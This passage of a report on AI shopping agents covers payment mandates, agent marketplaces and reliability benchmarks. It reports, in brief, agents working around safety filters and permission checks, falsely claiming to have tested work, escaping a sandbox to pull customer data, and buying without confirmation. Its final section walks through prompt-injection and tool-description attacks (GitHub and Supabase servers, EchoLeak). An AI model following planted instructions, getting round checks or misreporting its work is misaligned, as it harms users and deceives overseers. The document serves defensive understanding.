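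Having two mandates also helps the hotel bargain, because the 400-euro limit is in the payment mandate, which the supplier doesn't need in order to check the goods. The agent can also hide the names of the other approved suppliers. But a supplier that processes its own payments checks both mandates and can see the limit.

The limit doesn't stop a duplicate order, and neither does the hotel's own price check. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Credential providers may refuse a second use but don't have to, so the hotel still needs an idempotency key. For regular purchases such as filters, a mandate can set a frequency and a total budget, for example once a month and 1,000 euros in all.

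### What a valid mandate doesn't prove

An agent can make a bad purchase even with a valid mandate. AP2's security rules are based on the assumption that developers can't prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates only limit the damage. If a product page misleads the agent into paying 386 euros for a pump that the other approved supplier sells for 300, every check succeeds and the hotel loses 86 euros. Narrow limits help because an agent with a mandate for "one P-2560" can go wrong in far fewer ways than one with a mandate for "a suitable pump".

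It also doesn't prove that the manager wanted what the mandate describes. The agent writes the text, and if it has taken the wrong part number from the database, the manager may approve the wrong pump without noticing, since few hotel managers know their pumps by part number. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents signed mandates as the answer to purchases based on a model's "hallucination", but they work only if the person reads the mandate closely enough to catch the mistake.

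The signature can come from either the manager or the company behind the agent. In one version of the scheme, the manager signs with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer that the supplier trusts. In the other, the company signs with its own key after asking the manager, so the supplier has to trust that the company did ask.

AP2 leaves it to the card networks to decide who bears the loss in a dispute. A network can check the complaint against the signed mandates and receipts, which are better evidence than a log kept by one of the parties. AP2 also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, so the hotel's agent couldn't hand the purchase to a specialist buying agent.

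### Other payment schemes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, is UCP's main rival and gives an agent a similar way to check out at a shop. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, suits much smaller payments. A server responds to an agent's request with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then pays, typically in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request.

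The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the user approved in a form that banks and shops can check independently. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 setting out how the parties share a user's authorisation and Verifiable Intent setting out how they prove it.

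### The rise and fall of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. Users in the United States could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, with larger merchants to follow. ChatGPT sent the order to the seller through ACP, and the seller charged the card and shipped the goods. By March 2026, OpenAI had dropped the feature and introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

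OpenAI said the first version hadn't been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on product search. At launch, a customer could buy only one item at a time, which lends this explanation some support. But Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that shoppers were only about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Press reports also cited the small number of merchants that had gone live and the difficulty of keeping their prices and stock up to date in ChatGPT.

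These explanations are compatible, and no public data shows how much each one matters. Walmart is a single retailer that would rather have customers on its own site, but its figure suggests that a working checkout wasn't enough to get people to buy in ChatGPT. People were happy to ask ChatGPT about products but preferred to pay somewhere familiar.

### Agent shopping in late 2026

OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Only Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet.

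The new design requires less of merchants, who can accept the wallet with their existing payment systems as long as they don't block the agent or mistake its purchase for fraud. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, within set spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). An open mandate expresses these kinds of limits, but for now the person still has to be present.

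Most agents in fact shop without a commerce protocol. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports on orders at the shops that use the company's fraud-prevention service. In the week of 23 November, these were the agents with the most orders:

| Agent | Share of agent orders | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | The shop's web pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | The shop's web pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | ACP |
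| Instinct | 6% | The shop's web pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | The shop's web pages |
| Google | 2% | UCP |

Web pages accounted for 80% of agent orders in late November, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. The shift came after Meta released Muse, which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September. Protocols' share fell from 85% to 20%, but total agent orders grew about sixteenfold over the same period, which implies that protocol orders nearly quadrupled. Orders through web pages grew much faster because agents that fill in web forms can buy from shops that have done nothing to prepare for them.

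Forter also counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, but the base was tiny and Forter doesn't publish the number of orders. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times figures from Stripe, which recorded 20 million dollars in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That equals about one dollar for every 2,000 of the 40 billion dollars in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research said that the technology was only three months old and that customers who used it seemed to be coming back.

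Lack of trust is one obstacle to buying through agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Shoppers have some reason for caution. Visa had 22 personal agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Better mandates wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because they happened before payment.

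### Shops that admit agents and shops that block them

An agent that uses a shop's web pages looks much like the automated programs that shops already try to keep out, such as those that copy prices or test stolen cards. A shop that blocks all such programs also turns away customers who have sent an agent. Forter advises shops to judge each order instead, and to recognise agents that sign their requests, though it sells a service for judging orders and so isn't a neutral adviser.

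Retailers have different policies on outside agents. Walmart's partnership with Google lets shoppers find and buy its products through Gemini, and Target's customers can get product ideas in ChatGPT and buy the products in a single checkout. Home Depot has expanded its own assistant to all its stores. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), although UCP's website now lists Amazon among the protocol's developers.

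Large retailers have a commercial reason to prefer their own assistants. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year. Walmart reports that users of its Sparky assistant spend 35% more per order than the average customer, though those users may already have been bigger spenders.

Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon for users. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's platform, but on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order.

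Amazon had relied on anti-hacking laws, which apply to someone who "accesses" a computer without permission. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win on this point. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

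The ruling against Amazon concerned a temporary order and one kind of legal claim. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further, concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for agents, and PYMNTS still described Amazon as blocking them in October. A supplier's web shop may therefore block the hotel's agent even if the law allows the agent to use it. The hotel can avoid this problem with an agent that signs its requests or a supplier that supports a commerce protocol.

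### When agents bargain with each other

So far only the buyer has had an agent. If the supplier has one too, the price may depend on which agent negotiates better. Two experiments have studied whole markets in which both buyers and sellers use agents.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is a simulated market with made-up customers and businesses. The main experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as finding a restaurant with particular dishes and amenities. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Because the researchers had set each customer's needs and each business's prices, they could compare the value customers got with the best possible result.

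The strongest models came close to the best result when the search gave them the right businesses, but did much worse with more realistic searches. More search results didn't help, because most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. If real agents behave this way, suppliers will compete to answer first rather than to offer a good price. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may favour the first offer less. In any case, the hotel can avoid the problem by having code collect and sort the offers, as in the section on MCP.

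In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee had a budget of 100 dollars. Their agents then posted offers and haggled without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over 4,000 dollars, an average of about 22 dollars per deal, and the employees exchanged the real goods afterward.

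Anthropic ran the market four times, once for real and three times for comparison. In some runs, a weaker model represented some of the participants. People with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they had done worse. Instructions to bargain hard or be friendly made no clear difference. The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things, all through one company's models, so the size of the effect may be quite different between a hotel and a supplier. But a hotel manager would be even less likely to notice a poor deal, because the manager sees only one price. A mandate with a limit of 400 euros would allow a purchase at 386 even if a better agent could have got the pump for 350.

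## How often multi-step tasks succeed

One wrong step can ruin a multi-step task, as when an agent gets a good price for a pump but books the engineer for the wrong day. If a job has 30 steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*³⁰. That is about 21% if *p* is 0.95 and 74% if *p* is 0.99. To complete 90% of such jobs, the agent could fail at no more than about one step in 285.

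### Why real agents depart from the formula

Agents can repair some of their mistakes, for instance by correcting a part number after the supplier returns an error. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five errors ends up with 99% of steps right, which raises its success rate on the 30-step job from 21% to 74%.

In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found signs of such repairs in Toolathlon, a test of office and technical work. Models whose tool calls failed more often didn't have significantly lower overall success rates, perhaps because they learned how a tool worked from its error messages. But the repairs were incomplete, since most models did worse on runs that contained errors.

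Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an agent misreads the instruction in 5% of jobs, which spoils all 30 steps, and makes no other mistakes. The whole job then succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as each step.

Real results fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of legal work in which each task has 23 to 194 criteria. The model met 90.8% of criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.1% of tasks. If it had missed criteria independently at that average rate, it would have fully passed just 11% of tasks even if every task had only 23 criteria, so the misses must have clustered in some tasks.

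The number of steps also predicts difficulty imperfectly. When Li and colleagues sorted their tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models took, the shortest tasks were generally the easiest. But the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and two of the leading models did better on the longest. The researchers suspect that models often fail because they stop before looking at enough of the available information.

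### Two agents that both average 80%

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

| Agent | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable: succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
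| Predictable: always succeeds on four tasks in five, never on the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The hotel can test the predictable agent to find out which tasks it can't do, and give those to a person. The unpredictable agent could fail at any task. Having it try again would usually help, but only if the hotel can detect the failure and the failed attempt did no harm.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

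pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If four out of five runs succeed, there are 10 possible pairs of runs, and 6 of them consist of two successes. The estimate of pass^2 for that task is therefore 60%.

### Customer service with a simulated customer

In τ-bench, an agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has company rules to follow and tools to read and change a database. A language model plays the customer and follows an instruction hidden from the agent, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary facts, such as the amount of a refund. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for instance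 by returning an item before the customer has confirmed.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. With the same 61.2% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of the agent's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent used a wrong input or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it misunderstood the rules, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

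Later versions test more kinds of conversation. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds telecom problems in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when they troubleshoot a phone with a support agent. τ-trait, described in *CAST* (2026), has 218 tasks in retail, air travel, telecom and telehealth, and varies how the simulated customers behave.

### Tests with real tools

Scores have risen quickly on tests in which an agent has to combine several tools or finish a whole job:

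| Benchmark | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 44.5% (GPT-5, at launch) | 83.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Toolathlon | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025) | 80.6% (Claude Opus 5, September 2026, repaired tasks) |
| AutomationBench | 17.4% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

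*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 questions that require information from real MCP servers. The questions never name the tools, and the agent typically has about 15 available and needs four. A language model compares the final answer with a list of facts, and the agent passes if the answer covers at least three quarters of them. If the question were about the hotel's pump, an answer with the right part, price and stock could pass even if it left out the nine-day wait for dispatch.

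The rise in scores since launch may partly reflect changes to the test. Scale AI's *open sourcing mcp atlas* reported a score of 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the current paper reports about 70% for the same model. The recent figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.

Two smaller benchmarks use programs to check the results. *MCPMark* (2025) has 127 tasks in five environments, including GitHub, the note-taking service Notion and PostgreSQL databases. An agent might design a database for tracking projects or extract contact details into a spreadsheet file. Each task starts from a prepared state, and a program verifies the end state. *MCP-Universe* (2025) has 231 tasks on 11 real servers, and its checking programs look up the current answer for tasks whose answers change over time. Leading models struggled with it in 2025. Neither benchmark does much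 to test the links between systems. According to Li and colleagues, only about 10% of the MCP-Universe tasks involve more than one application, and MCPMark's instructions often spell out the steps.

Toolathlon is closer to the hotel's problem. Its 108 tasks cover 32 applications, most of them take about 20 turns, and the instructions are often as vague as a real user's. In one task, the agent has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each program they submitted, and enter grades in the course software. If a student submitted twice, the agent must use only the latest version. Each task has its own script to check the outcome.

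In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 61.7% on the original tasks. About a quarter of those tasks were impossible to complete as published, which limited any agent to roughly 75% and accounted for most of the model's apparent room for improvement. After the benchmark's creators reviewed and repaired the tasks, the same model scored 79.3%.

### Whole jobs

AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, puts an agent inside a simulated company with 47 applications. The agent gets one instruction and has to find the right APIs, make dozens of calls that depend on each other, follow company policies, and ignore deliberate distractions. It passes only if every required change is correct. The best score has roughly tripled since June, but the leading model still fails almost half the tasks.

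The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 21%. The index measures the quality of the finished work as well as the ability to connect tools, so an agent could make every call correctly and still produce work the client wouldn't accept.

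MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon are the closest of these tests to being solved. On the repaired Toolathlon, five Claude models score between 74.7% and 80.6%, and the newest doesn't score highest. The remaining tasks may be very hard, or some may still have faults. Models have more room to improve on AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's November comparison of models includes these two tests but not MCP-Atlas or Toolathlon.

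### Consistency and accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents had become more dependable as well as more accurate. The Princeton researchers studied 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some tool calls fail, and asked the agents to estimate whether they had succeeded.

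Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes, and how well the agents' confidence matched their results, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failed calls and changed formats, but many were sensitive to wording, so a customer who writes "end my plan" could get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription".

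How the researchers measured consistency affects this finding. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability *p*, they calculated (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, the unpredictable agent would score 0.36 and the predictable one 1. If an agent that failed every task improved enough to succeed in half its attempts at each task, its score would fall from 1 to 0, even though most users would prefer the improved agent. The measure is therefore useful for studying consistency separately from skill, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is less useful.

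The Toolathlon results give a more favourable picture. Anthropic ran several of its models three times on the original tasks:

| Model | Average | At least one success | Three successes | Share of tasks solved at least once that the model solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 54.6% | 28.7% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% | 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 61.7% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 87% |

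The last column is the fourth divided by the third. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 solved the same number of tasks at least once, but Mythos 5 succeeded on every attempt at more of them. The models are all Anthropic's, and Anthropic ran the test itself. Toolathlon also uses the same wording for a task on every attempt, so it can't detect the sensitivity to phrasing that Rabanser and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if agents have become more consistent at well-defined tasks but still react to small differences in how people phrase them.

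Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works without supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant if someone reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately. Before the hotel lets its agent order parts without approval, a developer should run the pump job many times in a test environment, using several wordings of the manager's instruction.

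### Faults in the tests

Tests of multi-step tasks can also have wrong answer keys, like the text-to-SQL tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy and most agents' predictability scores. With those tasks included, an agent that was confident in a correct answer had looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

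Simulated customers can also make mistakes. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer accepted the agent's choice of lamp without checking whether it met the request. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers do this too, so an agent should cope with it. But if the simulated customer misunderstands its hidden instruction, the agent may fail through no fault of its own.

Tests that use live services can change from week to week because a price moves, a website limits the number of requests, or someone renames a software project that the answer key mentions. To keep its Toolathlon results comparable, Anthropic used saved copies of financial data and fixed versions of the software. This also removes some of the changes that an agent would face in real use.

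Claude Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on the public Toolathlon leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic attributes the difference to 11 of the 324 leaderboard runs, which produced no record of any work and counted as failures. Toolathlon has only 108 tasks, so such details can easily cause a gap of three or four points between two models.

Using a language model to mark the answers adds further uncertainty. Three models marked the MCP-Atlas answers, and an agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on which one marked it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with one marker and fifth with another. Most agents also did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones, by up to 9.6 points. Some models may have seen public tasks during training, but Bandi and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't prove this.

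### Evidence from real use

Field reports describe harm that a success rate leaves out. A benchmark would count the deletion of Replit's customer data as one failed task, the same as a missing tracking number. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user, and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Readers can't tell from such reports how often agents fail, because people rarely report the jobs that go well.

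AI companies can measure how often particular problems occur by monitoring their models. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. The risk is higher over a long job, which contains many responses. If the cases were independent, a job with 300 responses would have less than a 3% chance of at least one such case. Anthropic's staff may also use the model very differently from other businesses, such as a hotel.

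Visa's shopping trials, described in the last section, are closer to what a customer would experience. They also show why a company should measure its own agent's performance. A general score can't show the hotel how often the model misreads suppliers' catalogues or how often staff give incomplete instructions.

### Failures that persist

Newer models are less likely to stop too soon. Bandi and colleagues used automated diagnosis to classify about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas. Stopping early accounted for 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but only 3.8% of Opus 4.7's. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 41.4% for GPT-5.4 to 3.6% for GPT-5.5.

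The newer models more often failed after they had found the information. Opus 4.7 combined its results incorrectly in 25% of its failures, or about one task in 20 overall. The diagnoses don't cover models released since, whose higher scores on whole jobs suggest they make fewer such mistakes.

Agents still often leave part of a long task undone. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long tasks carried out on a computer screen, Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 41.7% of tasks. Someone who has to find and finish the missing part may save much less time than the partial-credit score suggests.

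In the Princeton tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models, although the newest models had far fewer violations overall. Having a program calculate the amount instead of the agent can prevent many of these billing errors.

An agent's own report that a task is done isn't reliable. Anthropic describes a case from internal use in which Claude Mythos 5 said it had tested its work from start to finish when it hadn't. Mythos 5.1 makes false claims of completion less often, but the hotel still needs a separate check. When the agent reports that everything is in order, ordinary code can fetch the order and appointment again and check the part number, delivery date and visit time before the manager gets the message.

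## How attacks and errors pass between connected systems

Before it buys a pump, the hotel's agent reads a supplier's catalogue, messages from the repair firm's agent and perhaps a few web pages. Outsiders wrote all of this text, and any of it can affect what the agent does next. The systems are connected so that information such as a reply about stock can influence the order, but a false statement or planted instruction in one company's system can also lead to an action in another's.

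### Instructions and data in the same text

A language model can't keep instructions separate from data the way a conventional program can with a parameterised query. The host puts the manager's instruction, the tool descriptions and the suppliers' replies into one sequence of tokens, and the model has to judge which parts to obey. AI companies train their models to give the user's instructions more weight than text in a tool result, but this learned tendency can fail.

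Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the model mistakes the text for an instruction and follows it. For instance, a dishonest dealer could hide a note to AI agents in a product page where human customers wouldn't notice it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named the problem after SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection attack.

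Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but nobody has found a similarly reliable defence against prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The hotel's connections might compare like this:

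| Connection | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance database, read-only | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Supplier's catalogue | No | Yes | Yes, in the search terms |
| Web browser without logins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel's email account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The database and the catalogue are each fairly safe on their own, but an agent connected to both meets all three conditions. Email access alone meets all three, because anyone can write to the hotel and the agent can forward what it finds. Willison worries that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A supplier can secure its own server, but only the hotel knows which other systems its agent can reach.

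It is hard to block every way an agent can leak data. An agent can send data out by loading an image or giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the data. Data can also leak through an approved address. VentureBeat describes a test in which the security company PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to send out private files through Anthropic's own API, which the sandbox allowed it to contact.

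The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants the hotel to buy a particular pump, or to miss a payment deadline, doesn't need any data to leave the hotel.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

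An agent acts on someone else's behalf and is unusually easy to persuade. For example, a dishonest dealer can't log in to a hotel's database, but the hotel's agent can, so the dealer only has to influence what the agent asks for. Checking the login won't reveal the trick, because the request comes from an authorised account.

The same thing can happen even when no model has been misled. Suppose a booking system's MCP server handles every user's requests through one powerful account. A receptionist's agent could then read records that only the manager should see, because the server would use its own permissions instead of the receptionist's.

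Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP leaves more of these checks to developers. In the shopping basket example from the section on MCP, the basket's identifier now passes through the conversation, where planted text might get the model to reveal it. If the supplier's server doesn't check who owns a basket, anyone with the identifier can use it. Kale builds agent systems that connect through MCP, and he argues about who is responsible for the checks but doesn't count actual attacks.

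### Misleading tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are also written by outsiders, and the model receives them before it starts a task. A malicious server can therefore influence an agent even if the agent never calls the server's tools.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using two MCP servers, one for the messaging service WhatsApp and one that claimed to offer a random fact of the day. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains that the fact server first presented a harmless description, then replaced it with one that changed how the agent used the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number that the attacker controlled.

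MCP keeps servers apart, so the fact server had no direct access to the WhatsApp server. It could still influence how the model used WhatsApp, because the host gave both servers' descriptions to the same model. Asking the user for approval didn't help much, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and sending the message looked like ordinary use of it. A host that checks a server's description only at installation will also miss later changes to it.

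### Three demonstrations

In May 2025, Invariant Labs connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. A planted issue led the agent to read the user's private projects and publish details from them in a proposed code change that anyone could see. Willison notes that this one server met all three of his conditions. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone, because the agent had permission to make each call.

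Later that year, the security company General Analysis reported a similar problem with Supabase's MCP server. A developer's agent read customers' support tickets through an account with full access. An attacker planted a ticket that led the agent to copy secret tokens from another table into the ticket's replies, where the attacker could read them. Supabase recommended read-only access, which would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens there, and added a warning to the model around query results.

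EchoLeak, a flaw that the research group Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. An attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and put some of the documents' contents into the address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had lost data.

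These attacks were researchers' tests, and new ones appear constantly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, and one attack planted false information in an agent's memory. Willison observes that companies usually respond by blocking the particular route the researchers used to get data out, which leaves the model just as likely to follow planted text.

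Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools to target agents. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of planted instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures count attempted attacks, whether or not the agent followed the instructions.

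### Real losses

The best-documented losses have mostly come from simpler causes than a misled model.

The package postmark-mcp looked like an MCP server for Postmark, a service that sends emails for businesses, but an unrelated developer had published it. The first fifteen versions worked normally. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the next version secretly sent the developer a copy of every email sent through it. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, and Koi estimated that roughly 300 organisations used it, though nobody has established how many emails leaked. The developer removed the package from the public library, but this didn't disable the copies already installed. A company that used one had to delete it and replace any passwords it had sent by email.

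The theft from Salesloft in August 2025 was much larger. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, talked to visitors on companies' websites and saved the results in Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records. It did this with an access token for each company. A token works for whoever has it, so the attackers who stole Drift's tokens could query the customers' records directly, without tricking a model. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers had sometimes pasted into support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, but each company still had to replace any passwords and keys in its own records.

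In October 2026, an agent caused a breach at WorkOS, which sells login systems to software developers, including one for MCP servers. The agent's operator apparently never intended the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), an outsider began using the API of an internal WorkOS sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries and removed public access to the tool.

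A week later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the outsider as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX, a program that looks for ways to break into systems. WorkOS accepts that the contact was unintended and lists four gaps in its own security that let the agent in. The explanation comes from the researcher, but the records left the company whether or not it is correct. The breach required both a test environment that didn't contain the agent and an internal tool that the public could reach.

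### Tokens and prompts in other companies' hands

An agent may depend on more companies than its owner realises, and many of them hold keys or copies of its conversations. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI service keys of 1.4% of its users, according to *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who collect such keys to run models at the victim's expense.

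Prompts can be just as revealing, since a request to a model may contain the manager's instruction, the price limit and several database results. OpenRouter passes requests on to companies that run AI models, so a hotel that uses such a service may never have heard of the company that processes its guests' details. In November, OpenRouter dropped three of these companies after researchers discovered that attackers had been stealing prompts from them for months. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that OpenRouter withdrew 125 connections from the list it offers to customers who want no data kept.

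Attackers now use agents to look for credentials too. Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to get credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

### How often planted instructions work

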